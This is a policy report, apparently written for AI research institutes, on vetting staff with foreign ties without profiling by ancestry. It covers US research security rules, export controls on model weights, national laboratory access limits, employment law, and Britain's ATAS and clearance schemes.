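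*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design across science and engineering, comparing 6,926 scientists who had frequently published with Chinese co-authors to 13,685 matched colleagues. After 2018 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year. Some switched topics, which reduced the loss for scientists in general but not for those of Asian descent. By the end of 2021, 8% of the first group had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the matched colleagues. Asian scientists made up 56% of the first group and 64% of those in it who stopped publishing.

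People who stop publishing may have moved to industry or retired, so this isn't a count of people driven abroad. The funding figures also don't show whether agencies turned scientists down or scientists stopped applying. Together, the studies provide good evidence that the investigations damaged research and frightened people, but much weaker evidence that the investigations caused a large share of departures.

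### The case for looking harder at ties to China

Defenders of close scrutiny argue that investigators find so many people of Chinese descent because Chinese recruiters look for them. Recruiters do so because people who grew up in China speak the language, may have parents there, and may like the idea of going home. The Thousand Talents Plan largely targeted Chinese scientists abroad.

Court records fit this argument. In the cases Fang and Li studied where the alleged beneficiary was in China, 75% of defendants had Chinese names. Where the beneficiary was American, 10% had Chinese names and 72% had Western names. We would expect a disparity in charges if each side recruits the people it can most easily reach.

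Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. This makes coercion through relatives in China more of a concern, even for staff who are loyal to their employer.

An institute would be negligent to ignore these points. They explain why charges are unevenly spread, but not why cases against Chinese-named defendants failed more often, since prosecutors are supposed to have evidence against the individual regardless of whom recruiters prefer. Nor do they justify using ancestry to decide whom to vet, because ancestry is a poor guide to the risks that concern an institute.

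### Ancestry, citizenship and actual contacts

China's intelligence law binds Chinese citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a scientist who has become an American citizen has generally lost Chinese nationality, and one born in California to Chinese American parents probably never had it. Either might still have an aunt in Nanjing whom officials could visit. A colleague of Irish descent might be paid to run a laboratory in Shenzhen. Vetting by ancestry would treat the first two scientists alike and overlook the third scientist's tie to China.

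Jia and colleagues' study shows that surnames are a rough guide to who works with China. About 19,000 of the life scientists with foreign co-authors were classified by surname as Asian, and 47% of them had no co-author in China. Of the scientists who had co-authors in China, 71% were not Asian. "Asian" here includes people with Indian, Korean and Japanese names, and a joint paper is not in itself a security problem. Still, an institute that wanted to know who works with China would do far better to ask everyone than to go by surnames.

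A rule about contacts will still affect some groups more than others, because people who grew up in China know more people there. That can be defensible if the contact is relevant to the access. For example, a current contract with a Chinese military university is relevant to whether someone should be allowed to copy unreleased model weights, but a cousin who teaches primary school in Chengdu is not, unless there are signs of pressure.

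Treating a Chinese education as a warning sign would also sweep in a great many of the people an AI institute most wants to hire. MacroPolo, an American think tank, classified authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference by where they took their first degrees. Among top researchers working at American institutions, the changes were:

| First degree from | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 27% | 38% |
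| United States | 31% | 37% |
| Elsewhere | 42% | 25% |

Of these US-based researchers, 69% had taken their first degree abroad in 2019, and 63% in 2022. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) gives a higher share, about 72%, but for elite AI researchers generally, not only those in the United States. About a third of these elite researchers come from India or China. A screener can learn almost nothing about any one candidate from a flag that applies to more than a third of the strongest candidates.

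### Qian Xuesen

People who warn against driving researchers out often cite Qian Xuesen. He came from China to study in the United States in 1935, worked on rockets for the American military during the Second World War, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950, during the anti-communist scare, the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged Communist Party links, though he was never charged with spying. It began deportation proceedings but kept him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date.

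Qian left for China in 1955 and led the development of its ballistic missiles. Kim's paper quotes a former Secretary of the Navy who called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

A former White House research security official draws a general lesson from him in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem*. When the government refuses to fund someone because of foreign ties, the person still has the idea and now has a reason to take it elsewhere. The official also mentions Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish engineer who left the United States for lack of research support. Huawei later built on his coding method for 5G mobile networks.

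The mechanism is plausible, but Qian's case is an extreme example. Few people in the world had his knowledge, and China in 1955 had almost nobody else who could lead such a programme. Today more than half of NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China, so one more returning researcher would usually make much less difference. Qian's programme also had Soviet missiles and blueprints to work from. And we remember him because of what he went on to build, while policy papers don't mention the scientists who lost their clearances and spent the rest of their careers teaching.

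Exceptional researchers do still return to China. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Xie and colleagues report that an article on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending him home, but the article isn't evidence of why he left.

An institute can refuse someone permission to copy the model weights and still give them a job. A researcher who has interesting work and a clear explanation of the restriction has less reason to leave than one who is excluded without being told why.

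### Checks an institute can run on itself

An institute can find out whether its vetting relies on ancestry if it starts keeping records before anyone complains. It needs to record who was vetted, flagged or refused, and how long each case took. It also needs each person's ethnicity, which is sensitive information. Beaghley and colleagues recommend a voluntary survey for clearance applicants, separate from the vetting process, and an institute could do the same. Whoever holds the answers should not take part in vetting decisions. A lawyer should check the plan first, because some countries restrict the collection of such data.

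Suppose the invented 400-person institute vets 300 people over three years, and all 300 answer the survey. A flag means a screener asked for further inquiry.

| Flagged for inquiry | Chinese ancestry | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Has a paid post or funding abroad | 20 of 24 (83%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Has neither | 7 of 66 (11%) | 6 of 192 (3%) |
| All | 27 of 90 (30%) | 21 of 210 (10%) |

In the bottom row, one group is three times as likely to get a flag, but much of the difference comes from real ties abroad, and screeners treat both groups alike among people who have them. The problem is in the middle row, where people of Chinese ancestry with no paid post or funding abroad are still more than three times as likely to get a flag. If ancestry made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about one time in 40. This doesn't prove bias, but someone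 should read those 13 files.

The institute can also run its own outcome test. If 3 of the 27 flags on Chinese-descent staff uncovered a real problem (11%), compared with 7 of the 21 flags on other staff (33%), the screeners are probably flagging Chinese-descent staff on weaker grounds. The institute should then check where the flags came from, especially tips from colleagues, because a fair screener can still pass on other people's prejudice.

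Refusals will be too rare for percentages to be meaningful. With two or three a year, a reviewer should read them all, along with cases where the applicant withdrew after a long delay, because a four-month delay can have the same effect as a refusal without anyone having to sign one.

Written reasons let a reviewer check whether vetting amounts to profiling. Each should state a fact about the person, the access it is relevant to, and why a smaller restriction wouldn't be enough. For example, a screener might write, "Holds an undisclosed contract that gives another university ownership of her results, and has asked to copy the weights." "Links to China" is too vague, because it could refer to a contract or a relative. The institute can also take a sample of past files, remove names, birthplaces and photographs, replace each foreign country with a neutral label, and ask a second screener to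 decide again. If the decisions change, the institute should find out which detail made the difference. Sometimes it will be a legitimate one, such as a legal restriction on a particular country.

The institute should give the person affected its reasons, except what it must withhold by law or for a source's safety, and let them appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. Three weeks is a reasonable limit for the appeal, and the person should keep their pay and their other work until it is decided. Appeals also correct plain mistakes, such as a screener confusing two researchers who share a common Chinese name.

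Outside reviewers should check the figures, every refusal and a sample of approvals once a year. The approvals matter because leniency can be biased too, for example when an applicant named Weber is approved despite a post in Moscow. A personnel specialist from another institute and a lawyer who knows discrimination law could probably do the review in a few days. Small institutes could pool their counts, since one with 12 sensitive posts will never have enough cases to detect a pattern on its own. The reviewers should report to the governing board rather than the security office, and the board should have to reply in writing.

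## Applying the US rules on disclosure, access and hiring

Under US research security rules, an institute with federal grants has to collect disclosures and certifications from its senior researchers and keep some foreign nationals from accessing some technology. No general rule requires it to run background checks on its staff. If it chooses to run them, civil rights and immigration law limit how it can use a person's nationality, and state law may entitle that person to see the results.

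### Disclosures, certifications and training

Most of the disclosure rules come from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, and a defence act that became law the same month. Each senior researcher on a federal grant application must list the amount, type and source of all current and pending research support and certify that the list is complete. Agencies now use common forms, which also cover every academic or professional appointment, paid or unpaid, at home or abroad. The common wording should prevent some of the confusion that caused the China Initiative cases to fail.

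The same act limits the institute's liability. A funding agency can generally penalise the institute only if the institute failed to tell its researchers about the duty to disclose, or knew about an omission and did nothing before the application was submitted. An institute that asked clearly and was lied to is therefore in a fairly strong position.

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, senior researchers also certify that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment program, first when they apply and then every year of the award. A notice from the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2025) requires further certifications for proposals submitted on or after 2 December 2025, including one that senior researchers have completed research security training in the previous 12 months.

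Under NSPM-33, institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security programme. White House guidelines from 2024 require the programme to cover cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training, but not personnel vetting.

Universities also report foreign gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year to the Education Department. NSF collects a separate yearly report on support of $50,000 or more from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Both reports cover money the institution receives, so they would not include a private contract like the one Charles Lieber had with a university in Wuhan.

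The funders' rules cover the senior people named in a grant application. At the invented 400-person institute, the 12 people who can copy the unreleased model weights probably include a few systems administrators and doctoral students whom no application names. The institute can cover them too by having all 12 fill in the same form once a year. Nothing in federal law prevents this, as long as the institute asks everyone in the group the same questions.

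### The planned ban on working with restricted entities

NSF wants to stop its grant holders from working with restricted entities, which are organisations on government lists that limit dealings with them on security grounds. It set out the plan in a letter to researchers on 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. Under the plan, nobody could spend NSF money on research with a restricted entity or its employees. During an award, its senior researchers also could not hold a post at a restricted entity or take research support from one, even for unrelated work. The researchers and their institution would both have to certify this when they applied.

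Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent prohibit funds used select restricted party lists* counts 12 lists in the letter's appendix, from several departments including Defense, Commerce and the Treasury. A news report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* estimates that the lists cover nearly all Chinese research institutions. NSF previously tried to balance the risks and benefits of such collaborations, but now considers no safeguards sufficient when the listed organisations are involved.

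The plan would restrict many arrangements that do not meet the test for malign programmes. The invented professor's lecture contract was not malign, for example, but she would have to choose between the summer course and her NSF grant if the Chinese university is on any of the 12 lists and a fortnight's teaching counts as a position. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* warns its researchers about another common case, joint work with people who have left the university. A professor could not use an NSF grant to finish a paper with a former student who now works at a listed university.

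The ban does not depend on citizenship. A Chinese citizen employed at an American institute could continue to work on the grant, but an American with a visiting professorship at a listed university in Harbin could not.

An institution that signs a false certification risks liability under the False Claims Act as well as the loss of its grant, according to Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). The Act lets the government recover three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes recklessly. Steptoe also notes that the July letter left "collaboration" undefined, so the term might cover joint papers, shared data and visiting scholars. Steptoe is a law firm that sells advice on this subject, but an institute that certifies without checking the posts its researchers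 hold would be taking a real risk.

As of early December 2026, the ban is still a proposal. NSF meant to introduce it in the fiscal year that began on 1 October, together with new guidance for grant holders. The first draft of the guidance drew more than 3,000 comments, and the University of California urged NSF not to adopt it as written. NSF published a revised draft on 28 October. In *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), FASEB, a federation of 21 scientific societies, welcomed the changes to the part on the ban, which tie it to named lists, adopt definitions from statute and protect open conferences and exchanges.

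Others are less satisfied. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) called the new version "watered-down" but reported that research organisations still object to it, warning that it could complicate universities' compliance work and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. The two reactions are compatible, because a list of names can make a ban clearer without narrowing it.

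On 29 May the White House budget office published a wider draft rule that would block the use of federal grants for collaboration with a wide range of countries (Zhang, 2026, *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*). The rule is modelled on the law that stops NASA from funding cooperation with China. That law led to the prosecution of Anming Hu. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the Senate passed a temporary spending measure to keep the government from finalising or enforcing the rule until 11 December 2026.

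The Defense Department already has its own ban. The defence act for fiscal 2026 continues a limit on funding where a researcher receives support from an institution on the 1286 list, according to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, a summary by an association of research universities. An institute with grants from both agencies would find it simplest to check its senior researchers against all 12 lists now and to repeat the check with each funding application, because agencies keep adding names.

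### When a conversation counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and explaining a controlled process at a whiteboard can count as one. American citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum aren't foreign persons under the regulations, so the rule mainly affects students and staff on temporary visas.

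Most university research falls outside the regulations, because they exclude published material and research whose results the researchers intend to publish. Weights that an institute has decided to keep secret probably don't qualify for this exclusion. Even so, the institute needs a licence to show them to a foreign student only if a specific control applies to that technology and the student's country.

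No general export control on model weights appears to be in force. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of unreleased models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Few public institutes would have come near the threshold. By the usual estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion), about a sixteenth of the threshold.

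A model's answers are a more immediate problem than its weights. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that an output can be controlled technology, depending on what it contains. Suppose a doctoral student from China tests whether a borrowed model gives useful help with chemical weapons. If one answer includes controlled technical information, the institute may have exported it to China, even though the student never left the building and nobody knew in advance what the model would produce. The risk is largely confined to tests that try to draw out dangerous information, since someone who uses the same model to summarise papers is unlikely to come across any.

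The State Department administers a separate set of rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Under these rules, the government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. The Commerce Department does grant licences under its own rules, but each application covers one person and includes an assessment, based on their CV and background, of the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The person must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but none of comparable scope exists for Chinese nationals.

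Institutions that do controlled work usually manage it through a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may use the technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. For AI, Just Security would add a log of the prompts given to an internal model and its outputs. An ordinary access log records who opened a file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

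Suppose six people at the invented institute are to run the chemical weapons tests. Three are American citizens, one is a permanent resident from India, and two are Chinese doctoral students on visas. The plan would name the project, a locked room, a separate set of accounts and the person in charge. The permanent resident takes part on the same terms as the citizens. The two students can't see the prompts, the answers or the detailed results, so the institute gives them a different evaluation, such as testing how well the model translates. They keep their jobs and their ordinary access to the model. When the project ends, the person in charge closes the accounts and decides who may read the report.

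Just Security also recommends screening questions based on section 126.18 of the arms regulations. Under that section, nationality alone does not disqualify someone. The screener considers "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties. The section's exemption was written for foreign companies that already have American approval to receive military technology, so an American institute can use the questions but not the exemption.

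Institutes need to consider export controls before a project looks sensitive. An employer petitioning for an H-1B or another common work visa must certify whether the worker's access to technology will require an export licence. Someone at the institute is therefore already signing a statement about the access of each recruit it sponsors for these visas, perhaps without asking the person who runs the computing cluster.

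### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The government can also impose a control on one company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any destination abroad or to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both models. Just Security reports that the company suspended the models worldwide because it had no way to screen its users by nationality.

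The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation, and Anthropic began to restore access. The settlement covered only those two models. Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI laboratories from the most advanced models altogether, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. They left the idea out of a June executive order after the industry objected.

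A public institute is an unlikely target for such a letter, since few have models that advanced. It could still be affected if the government imposed controls on a model whose weights a company had lent it. The institute would then presumably need licences for its own foreign staff. Anthropic had to shut everyone out because it could not tell which users were foreign persons. An institute with 12 people on the access list could comply within an hour if it knows which of them are foreign persons, but it would also need enough of the others to keep the system running. If the only two administrators who understand the storage cluster are on temporary visas, it should train a third before any letter comes.

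### Entry to Energy Department laboratories

The strictest nationality rules apply at three public laboratories that work on nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Since 15 April 2025 they have had to keep citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of all areas that are not open to the general public. Congress created this ban in the defence act for fiscal 2025 (U.S. Code, amendment notes). *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that Marco Rubio, then a senator, had proposed a version for all the Energy Department's laboratories, which Congress did not adopt.

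The current U.S. Code section, *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors from sensitive countries*, also covers nuclear weapons production plants and some naval propulsion sites. The restrictions don't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, or to parts of a site that do no work for the nuclear weapons agency. The Secretary of Energy can waive them for a named person, but must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that the visit serves national security, that the visitor will see no classified data, that other agencies have helped to reduce the risks, and that a background review found no unreported military or intelligence ties.

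That review, known as an indices check, is also required for visitors from any other country on the department's sensitive countries list. The FBI and the Director of National Intelligence supply any information they have on the visitor. Congress has said the check should take no more than 15 days, but this limit doesn't bind the agencies.

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) kept the existing bar on entry to Energy Department facilities by nationals of the four countries. It moved the bar from one title of the U.S. Code to another and left the department's earlier orders in force. A laboratory that was complying in November 2025 therefore had nothing to change on this point in January. Some accounts make the limits sound new, including the Washington Times (2025), which also wrote that they cover nationals of the four countries who carry out international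 nuclear inspections. The act specifically lets the Secretary admit people involved in those inspections.

At the weapons laboratories, the U.S. Code's *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities* (2025) also requires a full investigation of anyone who works in or around places with Restricted Data, the legal term for secret information about nuclear weapons. Few other federal laws make a public laboratory vet its staff. The requirement applies only where nuclear secrets are present, so it would not cover a room that contained only model weights.

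The bar concerns physical entry and does not mention remote accounts, although an account on the computer would be more useful than physical access to a Chinese citizen who wanted to copy a model. The laboratories have their own rules for remote access, and the more sensitive machines cannot be reached from outside.

The department's other 14 laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, do open science on some of the world's largest computers and admit people from all four countries after screening. At Berkeley Lab, one of the 14, visitors from countries not on the sensitive list need only a request filed with the department, not its approval, according to the lab's *Site Access for Foreign National Visitors*. A 2019 departmental order bars employees and contractors from joining talent programmes run by countries of concern.

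### How many people have access

Politicians on both sides of this debate quote figures for foreign access to the laboratories, and the figures count different things.

| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2023 | Citizens of all foreign countries granted access to premises, information or technology | About 40,000, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia |
| September 2021 to August 2024 | Visitors, or possibly visits, by nationality | 28,028 Chinese, 1,608 Russian, 304 Iranian |
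| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese nationals on short visits | About 1,900 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese nationals on long research assignments | About 1,300 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Chinese nationals formally employed | About 2,100 |
| Fiscal 2025 | Occasions on which Chinese nationals used shared research facilities, in person or remotely | More than 5,000 |

The first two rows come from the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). The first row is originally from the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the second from Senator Joni Ernst's office. The Free Beacon describes the second set of figures both as nearly 30,000 trips and as numbers of people, which can't both be right if anyone visited twice. The fiscal 2025 figures come from a letter to the Energy Secretary, which Senator Tom Cotton's office published in *Cotton, Lee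 to Wright* (2026).

Adding up the last four rows would count some people more than once, because one researcher could be an employee and also use a shared facility ten times. The figure of 8,000 people with access in 2023 isn't comparable with the figure of about 5,300 in 2025, because the earlier number includes Russians and people who received information without visiting. The figures don't measure how many of these people worked on anything sensitive. Cotton and his colleague Mike Lee evidently didn't know either, because their letter asked the department how many Chinese nationals could reach export-controlled technology.

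### The argument over a wider ban

In February 2025, the Senate's energy committee, which Lee chairs, held a hearing on foreign nationals at the laboratories. Supporters of tighter limits argued that China uses lawful access to collect American research and that existing screening was too weak to stop it. Opponents argued that the laboratories already screen visitors and restrict sensitive subjects, that they depend on foreign scientists, and that a general ban would drive talent to competitors.

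Supporters of a ban can show that many people have access and that Chinese law obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence, but they have not published a rate of theft among visitors. Opponents can easily document the laboratories' dependence on foreign researchers, but a scientist's value is no evidence that the screening works. For open research, the loss of foreign researchers under a ban looks fairly certain and the benefit doubtful, since the results will be published anyway. The case for a ban is stronger for unpublished work, though an institute could restrict access to the project instead of the whole site.

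Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act in March 2025. Cotton's office says Democrats on the energy committee are blocking it. Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, introduced a House version on 13 August 2026. It would cover all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the four countries. The Energy Secretary could grant waivers after consulting the department's counterintelligence office, but would have to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

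The Free Beacon expected the bill to get broad support from both parties. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. Both versions of the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one first.

If the GATE Act did pass, it would cover access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology", which would presumably include a remote account on one of its supercomputers, and it would cancel existing approvals. A university institute that trains its models at Argonne or Oak Ridge would have to take its Chinese doctoral students off those projects or find them computing time elsewhere. The effect on the 2,100 Chinese employees is less clear, because the wording quoted by the Free Beacon refers to visitors and people on assignment.

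### Whether the government will help with vetting

An institute can't check people against intelligence files, so it would benefit a lot if the government did so for it. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, appears to provide for this. It directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships to secure the most advanced models, and lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the things they may offer.

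The memorandum offers help to "willing AI companies", Just Security reports. A university or an independent public institute is not a company, so the memorandum gives it no claim to that help. Even for companies, vetting is only one form the assistance may take. A national laboratory doesn't need the offer, because the Energy Department already screens its visitors. An institute that has borrowed a company's weights could ask the company to include the institute's staff in any arrangement it makes, and should get the answer in writing before relying on it.

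Public institutes are more likely to benefit from advice. In the fiscal 2026 defence act, the U.S. Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI from theft by foreign states. The agency may work with research entities on the guidance and share it with them in classified or unclassified form. According to the Association of American Universities, the act also orders a study of whether the Pentagon should help selected universities build secure facilities and networks on campus. Neither provision will help an institute judge whether a particular applicant is safe to hire.

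### What employment law forbids

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers hiring, dismissal and the terms of a job, such as which systems someone may use. Title VI of the same act protects students from discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. An institute breaks the law if it refuses a researcher access to model weights because her parents came from Iran, even if its security office considers Iran a threat.

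In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), the Supreme Court decided that an employer doesn't violate Title VII simply by requiring American citizenship, but that such a rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A rule that excluded every foreign citizen would be easier to defend on this ground than one that excluded only Chinese citizens, although the first would exclude many more people.

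The Immigration and Nationality Act also bars employers with four or more staff from preferring citizens to other protected workers in recruitment, hiring and dismissal. Those workers include most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The rule does not protect people on student or work visas, but Title VII still applies to them. There are exceptions where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship.

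If an AI company offers to lend an institute its weights on condition that only American citizens work with them, the institute still can't use that condition to justify refusing to hire a permanent resident, because a private contract is not among the exceptions. The institute should ask which law the company has in mind. If it is export control law, the correct category is "US person", which includes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum.

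In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department complaint about its export checks. The department alleged that the company had combined those checks with its routine verification of new employees' right to work, and had made permanent residents show a foreign passport that the law did not require. An institute can avoid this problem by using separate forms for the two checks. The export form should go only to people who will work with controlled technology, and should ask all of them the same questions.

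The Fourteenth Amendment also limits state universities. Courts usually require a very strong justification when a state treats permanent residents worse than citizens. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that kept non-citizens out of most of the state's civil service.

### When citizenship may decide access

An institute may lawfully decide who gets access based on citizenship when a statute, export control, clearance requirement or government contract requires it to, but not merely because of a general worry about a country.

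| Situation at the institute | May citizenship decide? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese citizen without a green card wants to enter a closed area at Los Alamos | Yes. The statute requires it unless the Secretary grants a waiver |
| The work involves controlled technology, and the person's nationality requires a licence | Yes, until the licence arrives. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't need one |
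| The work is classified | Yes, through the clearance process |
| A federal contract limits the work to citizens | Yes, for that contract |
| The institute keeps its own unreleased weights, and no export control applies | No. It should ask everyone about posts, funding and contracts |
| A company wants only citizens to handle the weights it lends | Not on that ground alone |
| A senior researcher on an NSF grant has a post at a listed university | No. Under the planned ban, the post decides |

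In the fifth situation, the law is less settled for people on temporary visas than the table suggests. The immigration act doesn't protect them from a preference for citizens, and *Espinoza* leaves some room for a citizenship rule. A carefully written one might survive a challenge, but a rule about contracts and contacts carries less legal risk.

Title VII has a national security exception. An employer may turn down someone who has not met a security requirement for the job, but the requirement must come from a government programme under a statute or executive order. An institute's own policy doesn't qualify, however strict it is. The institute can, however, limit access by role, ask job-related questions and match the depth of its checks to the damage a role could do, because none of these measures depends on nationality.

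### Background reports in California

When an institute hires an outside firm to investigate applicants, the firm's findings count as a consumer report under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. The institute must tell the applicant about the report and get written permission. Before it rejects someone because of the report, it must give them a copy.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act is stricter. According to Just Security, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorisation and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He said a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

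The objection is persuasive if the report draws on confidential sources or would reveal to a hostile intelligence service what investigators look for. Just Security suggests that the government keep such information and send the employer only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a small set of sensitive AI jobs, which it has not done.

Most institutes will never have an assessment of that kind. Their reports will contain degrees, past jobs, court records, company directorships and posts listed on foreign university websites. Letting an applicant read these harms no one, and the applicant may correct mistakes. Doing the research in-house doesn't entirely avoid the duty, since a California employer that collects public records about an applicant's character or reputation for a hiring decision generally has to hand over copies. An institute in the state should therefore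 write every report assuming that its subject will read it.

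## Applying the rules in Britain, Canada, Europe and East Asia

Several other governments do some of the vetting that the United States leaves to institutes, but they tend to do it only once. Britain checks some foreign researchers before they start work, and Canada refuses certain grants to teams with ties to listed organisations. Most of these schemes would miss a researcher who arrives to do harmless work and gets access to unreleased model weights a year later.

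### Britain's certificate for foreign researchers

Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), many foreign researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they study or work in a sensitive subject in Britain. The aim is to stop them from passing on knowledge that could help build weapons of mass destruction or advanced conventional weapons.

Whether someone needs an ATAS certificate depends on their nationality, subject and job. The *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* exempts nationals of 38 countries, including every EU member, the United States, Japan and South Korea. A Chinese or Indian applicant may therefore need a certificate for a post that a French applicant could take without one, although the Foreign Office told UK Parliament (2023) that the scheme was "country-agnostic". The listed subjects include AI and computer science for research posts and research degrees,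 but not for taught master's courses.

The job rules leave out many people who handle model weights. They apply only to roles that include research at PhD level or above and fall under one of 21 occupation codes, none of which covers programmers or systems administrators. The employer must also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, so the scheme doesn't cover a stand-alone institute without one. The Foreign Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, also exempts people with permanent residence, dual nationals with a passport from an exempt country, and employed researchers on a Global Talent visa. That visa is for leaders in a field, so the scheme exempts some of the researchers an institute is most likely to trust with its best models.

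Applying is free. The applicant lists past jobs, publications, funding and two referees, and includes a research statement agreed with the institute. Officials compare the answers with academic and official records. They treat anything they can't confirm as false and refuse the application. This could disadvantage applicants whose former universities don't reply to letters. A refused applicant can appeal, or apply again for the same post after 90 days.

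The Foreign Office aims to decide on applications within 30 working days, or six weeks. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), 670 of the 33,945 applications from 1 January to 13 November 2025 (2%) took longer. If applications arrived evenly through the year, the share would be about 2.3% without those from the final six weeks, which couldn't yet have missed the target. The minister was asked for the longest wait but didn't give it.

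Universities notice more disruption than one would expect from the 2% figure. In a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 13th January 2026* (2026), Wendy Chamberlain, the member of parliament for St Andrews, described delays of up to six months. She said a tenth of the university's ATAS students had had their start dates affected. The 2% and the tenth can both be right, because a decision that takes five weeks meets the target but may still come after term has begun. The university makes no formal offer until the certificate arrives, and the student can't apply for a visa without that offer. An institute that recruits through the scheme should allow at least six weeks for the certificate, plus time for the visa.

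The government keeps refusals by nationality secret. When asked in Parliament how many Chinese applicants it had approved and refused each year, it declined to answer on national security grounds, according to Parallel Parliament. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the scheme stops many risky applicants or treats similar applicants alike.

### British security clearances and the AI Security Institute

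Britain also clears people for particular government posts. The department responsible for the post decides which level it needs. The government's guide, *National security vetting*, describes these main levels:

| Level | Usual reason | Main checks | Review due after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Any access to government assets | Identity, right to work, job history, unspent convictions | No fixed period |
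| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | Access to people, places or material at risk from terrorists | BPSS, a questionnaire, all convictions, Security Service (MI5) records | 10 years |
| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET material | As for CTC, plus credit history | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | As for SC, plus a full financial review and interviews with the person and their referees | 7 years |

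The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is not a formal clearance and employers carry it out themselves, so an institute could run much the same checks on its own staff without asking the government. Security Check (SC) clearance also covers people who could do as much damage as someone with SECRET access. A government department might use that provision for someone in charge of dangerous but unclassified model weights, though an independent university couldn't use it on its own.

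The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the vetting agency met its 25-day target for only 15% of CTC and SC cases in September 2022, and its 95-day target for just 7% of DV cases that April. By November the figures had risen to 36% and 54% respectively. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records a minister's reply to a question about CTC and SC times, which was that the agency "continues to meet" its performance targets, and the same reply about DV. The government reviews those targets regularly, so the ones met in 2025 may differ from those of 2022.

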